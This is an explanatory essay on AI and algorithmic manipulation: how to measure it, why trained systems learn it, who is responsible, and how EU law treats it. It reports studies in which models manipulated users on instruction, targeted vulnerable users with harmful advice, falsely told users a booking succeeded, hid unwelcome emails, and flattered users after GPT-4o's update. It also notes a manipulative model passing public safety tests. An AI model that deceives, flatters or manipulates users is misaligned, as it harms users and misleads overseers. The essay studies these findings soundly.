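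This study measured both whether people's choices changed and whether they departed from something close to the choices people endorsed. This standard was only approximate because people in the first experiment named a figure without learning what a buyer might do with their data, and in the second the researchers chose the standard themselves. The study describes dark patterns as designs that "try to steer users' choices", but its measure can't show whether a designer was trying to do so. If a designer had used three dots only to save space, just as many people would have chosen the worse package.

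The gap between definition and measure is wider in Zac and colleagues' study. They distinguish dark patterns from harmless nudges by their purpose and by who mainly benefits, but they measure how many people take up a financial product. The count shows that the designs work on people of all incomes and levels of education. It does not measure anyone's purpose or whether the buyers would have endorsed the purchase.

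A suspect tactic may also change nothing, because nearly everyone would have made the same choice without it. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports two experiments on cookie banners. In one, with 228 people, most participants agreed to every request, whether or not the banner pushed them to. In the other, with 255 people, the researchers reversed the designs to favour privacy, and defaults and obstruction did sway people.

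Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hiding information was particularly likely to manipulate people, while "must act now" messages did not make them more likely to buy a costly service. An inspector who searched the lamp company's messages for urgent language might therefore ban one that changes nobody's choice and overlook one that leaves out the price.

### A chatbot that argues for one side

The largest of these experiments involves conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The subject was a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and did so again. They could then act on that view, for instance by donating part of their bonus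 or staking it on their investment.

The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to learn more by reading cards and the rest to learn more by talking to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. They gave the model a hidden goal of moving participants to one side. In half of the conversations, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

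The effects were largest for investments. Among people who initially held the opposite view, 65% switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, 62% after talking to the model given only the goal, and 35% after reading the cards. The shares who then staked bonus money were 62%, 60% and 52%, respectively. On public policy, both kinds of conversation changed more minds than the cards and led more people to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. On health, the model given only the goal did worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already leaned towards (50% against 58%).

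The baseline explains some of this, because the cards were one-sided too. For investments, participants saw three arguments for one fund and three against the other. The study therefore compares a one-sided conversation with one-sided cards, and the model might have had a larger effect compared with balanced information or no information. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model did badly against them.

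The researchers also had a second language model check the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other model. This count is less reliable than the count of changed minds, because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a harder set with many borderline ones.

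One kind of conversation contained more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but in most comparisons the two changed people's views and behaviour about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, the results are a reason for caution about judging a chatbot by how many manipulative tactics it uses or how many people it persuades.

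Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people's choices changed and whether the model used suspect tactics, but not whether people moved away from choices they would endorse. The study counts a woman who moved her money because she finally understood the risk the same as one who moved it out of fright, so it calls its outcome "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy. There is some indirect evidence of harm, because the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for the risky fund with some people and the safe fund with others. It would be odd if the safe fund suited those who had preferred the risky one, and the risky fund suited those who had preferred the safe one. Measuring how many people ended up with the wrong fund would require a comparison group with full information and time to decide.

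The study defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing" a person's capacity to reason, but neither of its measures can detect whether the circumvention was deliberate. Where the researchers told the model to manipulate, we know they intended it. Nobody ordered the tactics in the other 8.8%, and the judging model had only the text as evidence.

### Tests that leave people out

Experiments on ten thousand people are slow and expensive, so many researchers test models on other software instead of people. For *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six language models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In one setting, the model sells a product and a scripted buyer asks five factual questions. A typical false answer gave a car's mileage as 90,000 km when it was actually 150,000. In the other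 five, the model bargains over tokens, argues the false side of a debate, shares a common fund, sits on a hiring committee, or sorts someone's email under instructions that discourage passing on complaints.

The researchers varied what the instructions permitted, what the model stood to gain and how much manipulation would help. They then ranked the six models by how much each manipulated in each of the first five settings, using only the scenarios that permitted manipulation. The model that ranked highest in the debate ranked lowest as a seller. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, and four pairs had negative correlations.

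Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 13,590 scenarios, because each correlation is based on only six models. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89, positive or negative, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the ten correlations does. The scores also measure very different things. In the common-fund game, the score is how little the model pays in. On the committee, it is how strongly the model favours one candidate in a private rating, before it speaks to anyone. A model could therefore contribute little to a common fund and still be honest when selling something, without being inconsistent in how it treats people's reasoning.

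Instructions have a clearer effect. In bargaining, all six models stopped lying about their valuations when the instructions banned manipulation, and lied in 30% to 59% of cases when the instructions allowed it. When allowed to sort the email freely, Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost none of the unwelcome messages, while Llama 3.3 mishandled them at a rate 72 percentage points higher than other messages. Even under a ban, Llama still hid about a fifth of them. A model's manipulation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what instructions it was given.

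This work measured suspect tactics and a few other kinds of self-serving behaviour. It measured whether minds changed only in the debates, where the jurors were also language models, and it had no standard for what anyone would endorse. Zaman and colleagues take their definition from the Google DeepMind study but leave out "deliberately", and they make no claims about what the models intend, so their measure matches their definition on that point. But the definition also requires influence that undermines "informed decision-making", and the scripted buyer makes no decisions, since it asks the same five questions whatever the seller replies.

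The lamp company can learn more about how its chatbot will behave by asking it about lamps, under the instructions it will have when deployed, than by checking its place in a ranking. To find out how the answers affect customers, the company will need to test the chatbot with customers.

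## Finding out why a system influences people as it does

An experiment with customers can show that a message changes what they buy. A function account also requires an explanation of why the message is on their screens, which the experiment can't provide. The lamp company could collect several kinds of evidence about why its software shows the basket line.

The optimisation objective is the easiest to check. We can use it to work out which effects could have kept the line on the screen, but not which ones did.

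The log of the trials provides more evidence. Suppose the software showed the basket line on 1% of screens in the first week, the line outsold the others, and its share then climbed to 70%. Its sales would explain its share. If a manager had instead fixed the line in place on the first morning, its sales would not explain its share, however good they were. The losing lines are also useful evidence. "One of our most popular lamps" conveys much the same thing about popularity without hinting that a stranger is about to take the lamp. If that line sold far worse, the basket line probably sold better because it made shoppers feel they had to hurry, which helps with the by-product problem.

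The engineer could also remove the reward for the effect by rerunning the trials with each line scored at random instead of by its sales. With 300 candidates, the basket line should win about one run in 300. If it wins eight runs out of ten on real sales and almost none on random scores, its sales are the reason it wins. If it keeps winning on random scores, something else favours it, perhaps a bug that always shows the first line on the list.

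Finally, she could stop rewarding the tactic by setting the software to ignore payments from anyone who saw the basket line, and watch what replaces it. If the software next settles on "Selling fast" and then on "Don't miss out", it keeps choosing messages that hurry customers. This test works only while the software is still learning.

### Drawing the incentive

If a system is too large to retrain just to answer a question, or doesn't exist yet, a designer can draw a causal influence diagram instead. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in detail. The diagram has three kinds of points: the system's decisions, facts about the world, and the rewards the system is trained to increase. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

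Take the feed that shows a man storm videos. It shows him ten videos on Monday and ten on Tuesday, and its reward is his total number of clicks. The decision is whether Monday's videos are about storms or gardens, and the user state is his mood on Tuesday. The diagram has two routes from the decision to the reward:

- Monday's videos → clicks
- Monday's videos → Tuesday's mood → clicks

He starts the week calm. Storm videos make him anxious by Tuesday, while garden videos leave him calm. His clicks on ten videos depend on his mood:

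| | When calm | When anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Garden videos | 4 | 2 |
| Storm videos | 3 | 7 |

On Tuesday the feed shows whichever kind suits his mood. Starting with gardens therefore gets 4 + 4 = 8 clicks, and starting with storms gets 3 + 7 = 10. A feed that learns to maximise the total will start with storms.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on something if it can change its reward by way of that thing. To check for one here, we keep Monday's storm videos but give the man the mood he would have had after garden videos. He is calm on Tuesday, and the total is 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 10. Since the totals differ, the feed has an incentive to influence his mood. Everitt and colleagues write the condition, leaving aside what the system can observe, as

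$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

for every best policy $\pi^*$. Here $U$ is the reward, $X$ is the mood, and $X_d$ is the mood that some other decision $d$ would have produced.

They also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing in question, to the reward. A designer can therefore rule out an incentive without knowing any of the numbers, but she needs them to establish that one exists. For example, the incentive would vanish if the man's clicks turned out not to depend on his mood.

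One repair is to cut this path in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made. The man in our example would originally have clicked on four garden videos or three storm videos, so the feed would show him garden videos. The predictions have to be based on data from posts shown one at a time, or they will include the effects of earlier posts. The repair still allows influence, since storm videos would make him anxious, but the feed would get no extra reward from his anxiety.

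### Looking further ahead

If the feed's reward were Monday's clicks alone, it would show gardens, by 4 clicks to 3. The storms pay only because the feed also counts Tuesday. Many learning systems count later rewards at a discount, multiplying them by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The feed then prefers storms when

$$3 + 7\gamma > 4 + 4\gamma, \qquad \text{that is, when } \gamma > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

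So one number in the settings can decide whether the feed makes him anxious, with the man and the videos unchanged.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which the same thing happened. A standard learning algorithm recommended political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more often.

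Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why a diagram drawn from the system's own data can leave out the reason users respond as they do. In their example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because he recognises his friends in the photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, yet an article on national politics will appeal more to her. An auditor therefore has to add the users' interests to the diagram, although the system has no record of them.

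A short horizon is not a reliable safeguard either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "hidden" when a system learns as if it weren't there. In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to guess in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then ran several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now guessed above 0.5, though the scoring had not changed.

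Companies do something similar whenever they keep the version with the best results. The lamp company's software looks at one payment at a time, but if the engineer keeps whichever settings produced the best quarterly results, she is selecting for effects that take three months to appear. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises the same worry about the repeated retraining and tuning of recommender systems.

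### What an incentive doesn't prove

A system may never act on an incentive, because it has too little data or capacity, or because training produces another strategy that works well enough. Acting on an incentive can also be harmless. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it has to do so to be useful.

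A system can also produce manipulative language without an incentive. A language model can learn a manipulative phrase by imitation, and an untrained system could in principle produce one by chance.

Even when a system does what its incentive favours, that incentive may not be the reason. If one figure in the table is changed so that the man clicks on five storm videos when calm, starting with storms gets 5 + 7 = 12 clicks and starting with gardens gets 4 + 5 = 9. The feed still has an incentive to influence his mood, because storms would get only 10 clicks without the change of mood. But that is more than 9, so the feed would show him storms even if they had no effect on his mood.

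Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws one has to know what causes what. That is a lot to know about a chatbot, where it isn't even clear whether the diagram should show a user's beliefs and preferences as one point or two.

### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards replies rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down, then collected new conversations.

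In one setting, users confided a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot therapist. When every user rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so within a few rounds. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others sensible advice. It distinguished the two groups by hints in their background information, even when the hints didn't describe anyone as gullible.

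The model had hardly ever given this encouragement before the training, and afterwards it did so only with the users on whom the encouragement worked. This is strong evidence that the encouragement arose because of its effect on ratings.

In a second setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The ratings seem to have favoured avoiding the bad news, whether by lying or by other means.

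The model's explanations were less useful. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Such reasoning doesn't reliably reflect what produces a reply, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. They tried training over as many as ten conversation steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

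These experiments used simulated users, so they show what such training can produce if some people reward it, but not how many people do. Meta has since published a comparison with real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three versions of a larger Llama model to be helpful and safe, giving the likelihood of receiving a heart emoji a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

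| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People tend to send a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

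The version with no weight on hearts serves the same purpose as the lamp engineer's random scores. The comparison is imperfect because more weight on hearts left less room for improving helpfulness, and helpfulness scores fell, so some changes might come from weaker training on helpfulness. That is unlikely for the goodbyes, given how well goodbyes did in the data. It is also hard to imagine a company planning a chatbot that tries to end conversations.

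The goodbyes are there because of their effect on users, but that doesn't make them manipulative, since a needless goodbye doesn't bypass anyone's judgement. The warmer tone that came with them is harder to assess. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and Han and colleagues did not measure whether those users were better off.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

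On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot. Three days later it began withdrawing the update completely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company says it did not intend these effects.

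The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. The company had no specific test for flattery before release. Its other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

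*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, partly documents how OpenAI chose among versions of a ChatGPT update. Its engineers made many versions and tested a handful on users. OpenAI released one known as HH. According to four employees, users had preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

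The thumbs-up reward signal could have reinforced flattery, but it also rewards correct answers. The trial is more informative. OpenAI chose HH partly because users liked it, so whatever they liked about it helps explain why OpenAI released it to everyone else. But users were comparing whole versions, and they may have preferred HH for the quality of its answers, with the flattery as a by-product. OpenAI could check by showing people the same answers with and without the flattery and comparing the ratings.

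The company's account doesn't mention retraining the model without the ratings while keeping everything else the same. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that its training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Going back to the previous version was not a controlled comparison, because the two versions also differed in other ways. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes the version OpenAI went back to. That version's flattery was already there in March, so the signal added in April can't explain it.

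Neither account describes a test of whether the model changes tactics. OpenAI could penalise flattery, leave the ratings in place, and check whether the next version pleases users in another way, such as by leaving out bad news.

The flattery therefore probably reached people partly because people approved of it in training and in the trial, but nobody has shown how much their approval contributed.

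OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But a longer horizon also made the storm videos succeed, so a model trained this way could score better by making people depend on it. Whether it does will depend on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, because counting how often people come back would not distinguish satisfaction from dependence.

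### A score for behaviour that looks intentional

A proposal from May 2026 would measure the system's general behaviour instead of the history of a particular message. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, set out a Functional Intentionality Test, which makes no claim about consciousness. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** it keeps to a stable objective.
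- **Foresight:** it anticipates later consequences.
- **Volition:** it starts things without a prompt.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan despite interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps fit together as means to its goal.

The average sets the system's level. An average below 1 is level 0, and levels 1 to 4 start at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Higher levels call for closer oversight. A hypothetical system that drafts contracts averages about 3.0, so Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that a lawyer approve its key clauses.

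The lamp company's software might score 4 for purpose, 0 for foresight, 1 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 1 for coherence. That averages 1.8, which is level 1. An assistant that plans a family's holiday honestly and well might score 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, which averages 3.8 and is level 4, the highest. Ranking the honest assistant above software that panics people is reasonable for a test of how much oversight a system needs, since a capable planner can do more damage if it goes wrong. But we can't learn from the level why the basket line is on the screen.

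Averaging also hides differences. A system with no foresight and full marks on everything else scores 3.2, which puts it at the same level as the contract drafter. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend using the separate scores to decide what to restrict, for example by limiting a system's memory to reduce its temporal commitment. They present the test as an unvalidated proposal. The thresholds are provisional, nobody has shown that human scorers would agree, and a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

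### What an outsider can find out

Outside researchers usually can't see a system's objective or logs, and they can't retrain it. Almost all popular platforms keep their recommender systems secret, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out, and they have little reason to help with research that might embarrass them. When that paper appeared in 2023, Twitter had published parts of its algorithm but not the trained weights, which an auditor would need most.

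She can still measure what a system does to people, with experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. She can also use test accounts to look for signs that people's reactions influence what they see. She might open 200 accounts with the lamp company, have them all buy when the basket line appears, and then have half stop buying. If the line gradually disappears only from the accounts that stopped, their purchases had been keeping it there.

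If the line doesn't fade, she has learned very little, because the software may learn from all its customers together, and a hundred accounts among a million would hardly affect it. If the line does fade, she knows that buying kept it there, but not whether panic made people buy. She also can't tell whether the software learned the pattern or an employee wrote a rule to produce it.

A clean test result is also weak evidence that a system doesn't manipulate people. Williams and colleagues trained a model to exploit the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice, and it scored no worse than the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training could improve a model's scores without removing the behaviour. If 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible, an outsider who imitates users at random needs about 150 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one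 susceptible user. She also has to imitate that user well enough to trigger the behaviour.

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery almost at once, without access to any records. They could guess that the model flattered them because people reward flattery, but the evidence about the ratings and the trial came from OpenAI and its employees.

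## Assigning responsibility when nobody intended the effect

OpenAI says it did not intend its April 2025 update to flatter people. The company may still be responsible for the flattery, because people are often responsible for effects they didn't intend. If a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message, we blame him even though he didn't mean to hit anyone, because he could have foreseen the danger and could easily have put the phone away.

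### What a designer could have predicted

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, apply similar reasoning to designers. One of their eight principles makes the creators of a persuasive technology responsible for "all reasonably predictable outcomes of its use". In their example, someone persuades a stranger to eat more fruit, and the stranger dies of an allergic reaction to a kumquat. The persuader isn't responsible because few people are allergic to kumquats, but he would be if the allergy were common.

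Their flow chart sorts the possible cases like this:

| Outcome | Ethical | Unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The middle row treats harms and benefits differently. Under it, if the lamp company's engineer could have predicted what her software would do, she is at fault when it panics customers into buying lamps, but not responsible when it gets smoke alarms into people's homes. It would be more consistent with the principle to hold her responsible for both but not praise her for the alarms, since she wasn't trying to protect anyone.

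If a slot machine entices people to gamble away their savings, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold its creators and purchasers responsible, along with the gamblers. They don't blame the machine, because they think computers can't form intentions or make choices of their own.

Whether an outcome was predictable depends on how we describe it. The engineer could have predicted that software rewarded only for payments might settle on a line that hurries people, but not that the line would be "Four other people have this in their basket right now". Courts face the same problem with accidents. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen had left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held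 that it was enough that anyone could have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen an explosion. By the same reasoning, the engineer can be held responsible without having foreseen the wording.

The description can also be too broad, since every shopkeeper can predict that some customer will regret a purchase. A fairer test is whether the designer could have predicted the problem in enough detail to do something about it. The prediction that the software may pick messages hinting at a nonexistent shortage passes this test, because she could filter them out.

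More effects also become predictable as people learn more. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander recommend extensive user testing, and give the example of a simulated baby meant to put teenagers off early parenthood. It might cry the night before a student's college entrance test, so the designer should anticipate this and perhaps add an off switch. An engineer today can also read the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot trained on approval learned to single out the users who rewarded bad advice, so she could hardly claim to be surprised by a similar result in her own product.

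### How much care is enough

On one view, a designer's carelessness can make her system manipulative. Carelessness seems a better reason for blaming the designer than for calling the system manipulative, but we still need to know how much care she owed.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known answer in 1947, in an American case about a barge that had broken loose. Someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

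$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose 50,000 customers a month see the basket line. It changes the choices of 3,000 of them, and 2,000 of those regret buying. If each pays $10 in postage to return the lamp, they lose $20,000 a month in total. Before the trials began, the engineer might have put the chance of ending up with such a line at one in five, for an expected loss of $4,000 a month. Paying someone to read the shortlisted lines would have cost $1,500 once, so skipping that check was negligent. Even if the chance were one in twenty, the expected loss would be $1,000 a month, and the total would exceed the cost of the check by the second month.

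Profit from the regretted purchases should not count towards the burden, though the company might want to include it. Dropping the line would lose the company 3,000 sales a month, but 2,000 of those are the regretted purchases. If their profit counted, the company could use the gains from its carelessness to excuse it.

The formula works less well for harms without an obvious price, such as a year of evenings spent on things someone never planned to do.

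### Graff's autonomy risk view

Harms of that kind are Graff's main concern. On his autonomy risk view, online influence is *pro tanto* wrongful if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. Such influence is a form of negligence. A housing company that neglects a building until it collapses on its tenants has wronged them, whatever it intended, and Graff thinks a platform that neglects its users' autonomy wrongs them in the same way.

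He defines autonomy as being at least part-author of one's own life, and he sets two conditions for it. A person must be able, often enough, to act on considerations that really count in favour of what she does. Her choices must also fit with her commitments and plans.

The second condition covers influence that looks harmless one message at a time. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Sharely shows her the advertisement for concert tickets, with a truthful explanation that her activity suggests she would like to go out more. She thinks it over, agrees and goes. Her reason for going is sound. But if Sharely does this whenever Alice logs in feeling insecure, she may never learn French, and she may come to doubt that she ever cared about languages.

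Graff gives two reasons to expect this from learning algorithms. They play on any mood that raises their score, whereas a considerate friend would play on a mood only for something she thought important. They are also precise, since they can detect moods from signs such as scrolling and cursor movements. Graff cites a Facebook document, leaked in 2017, about identifying when teenagers felt anxious or useless. Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

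Many ordinary influences seem to meet Graff's conditions too. A baker lets the smell of warm bread drift into the street, and every morning it draws in a few people who had resolved to eat less. He knows this happens and could fit a filter. A friend who keeps suggesting concerts on Alice's French evenings could also stop. If the baker and the friend are doing something even slightly wrong, then so is nearly everyone.

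Graff can reply that autonomy comes in degrees, and that he objects only to influence that is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. He gives a similar answer to Nys and Engelen, who object that views like his assume people would choose rationally without the influence, when in fact accidents of their surroundings would still lead them astray. Graff says that everyday life doesn't have to be free of such accidents, only better for autonomy than the feed. He thinks it is, because social media target individual weaknesses. The smell from a bakery, by contrast, reaches everybody alike and doesn't adapt to each customer.

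This reply clears the baker, but it probably clears the basket line too. Every customer sees the same words, and one unwanted lamp doesn't substantially reduce anyone's autonomy. Learned Hand's formula gives a different result because it adds up small losses across thousands of people. Graff's view is therefore better suited to judging a feed that someone uses every day than a single message in a shop.

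The contrast between feeds and ordinary life can also be disputed. Holmen (2023) argues that the technical features of personalised advertising, such as rearranging a website to show each customer what they are likely to want first, don't currently show that it is especially sinister for consumers' autonomy. Graff says that his own examples mostly illustrate the risk and are not comprehensive evidence that it occurs, and that findings on social media and self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive. So "predictably" is the hardest part of his view to establish. A researcher could test it on Sharely by asking people in January how they want to spend their evenings, randomly assigning half of them to a version that ignores their moods, and checking in December which group had kept to its plans.

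Graff stays neutral on whether the influence he criticises is manipulation, and he doesn't need to settle that to assign blame. Suppose a council digs up a road at night for a month when it could have worked by day, and the residents are too tired to think straight. On Graff's view, the council has wronged them in much the same way as a careless platform would. But a feed, unlike roadworks, does something like getting louder outside the flats of the lightest sleepers, which is largely why Graff expects feeds to do so much damage. His argument therefore relies on the same fact that Pepp and colleagues use to define manipulation, that the influence is there because of its effect on people.

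### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has been in place since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but they don't bind the courts. Breaching the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

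Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The European Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly than its ordinary meaning, which suggests that somebody had a purpose. It includes techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and applies the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn these techniques from its training data, for example, or because people rate it well for using them.

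The guidelines make an exception for behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The word "incidental" suggests a by-product, such as panic that contributes nothing to sales. But because of the proviso, whether a by-product counts as purposeful manipulation could depend on how careful the company was. This is close to the view that carelessness makes a system manipulative. That is a strange way to define "purposefully", but it is a reasonable safety rule because it gives companies a reason to check for such effects.

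A court might not accept such a broad reading. The Commission's guidelines say that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines, and a company could cite this in its defense.

The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. According to the European Commission, an intention to distort behaviour is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the objective may be one that the system itself implicitly pursues. In one of its examples, a provider intends a well-being chatbot to keep people healthy. If the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and one of them has a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the provider did not intend any of this.

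The Commission's best argument that a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative without a human purpose behind it rests on the word "effect". If manipulative techniques always needed a human purpose, a company without one would escape the prohibition whatever effect its technique had. The argument isn't conclusive, because "effect" would still matter for subliminal techniques, which the Act doesn't require to be purposeful.

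The distortion must cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". This alone is only simple dependence, so the Act also requires that the technique appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says that to make an informed decision, people must know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may affect their own behaviour. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions include similar information, but Tarsney's test is whether the person would endorse her choice, while the Act concerns her ability to make an informed one.

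Read literally, the phrase would require proof that a particular person's decision depended on the technique, which experiments can rarely provide. The guidelines require only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link. The effect need not have happened yet, as long as the scientific evidence and what is known about the system's influence in real life sufficiently indicate that the system is capable of it. An authority would normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, but could consider specific individuals if the manipulation is personalised. A randomised experiment on customers should easily meet this standard.

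Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission would consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It would also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what the company did to prevent it. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander gave foreseeability a similar role. The guidelines add that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but don't specify in which direction.

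The ban requires harm, so it doesn't cover benevolent manipulation. In one example from the Commission's guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts.

### Consumer law, platforms and Californian privacy rules

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test with a lower threshold. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer, even with accurate information, and to cause her to take a transactional decision she would not have taken otherwise. As the European Commission notes, nobody has to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour, and the test does not require significant harm. The EU's Court of Justice also reads "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 case about a laptop advertised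 at a discount, it held that the term includes the decision to enter a shop.

The Directive requires authorities to be able to stop misleading practices without proof of intention or even negligence. In 2015 the Court applied it to UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. UPC could not defend itself by saying that it had made one unintended mistake affecting one person. The lamp company's clerk made much the same error with the closing date of the sale.

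Purpose does matter for some practices that the Directive bans outright. One is falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". That wording covers a manager who puts up a false deadline to hurry people but not the clerk, so an authority would have to use the general test against the clerk.

The average consumer is supposed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A company could argue that such a person would realise she cannot tell from four baskets how many lamps are in the warehouse. That argument weakened in 2024, when the Court held in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may still impair an average consumer's decisions.

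Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The wording concerns how an interface works and doesn't mention anyone's aim. But the Act doesn't define "manipulates", so a company could still argue that manipulation requires intent. The article also exempts practices covered by the consumer directive or by data protection law, so it doesn't apply to most sales messages or most requests for consent to tracking. Nor does it apply to a shop that sells only its own lamps, because such a shop isn't an online platform.

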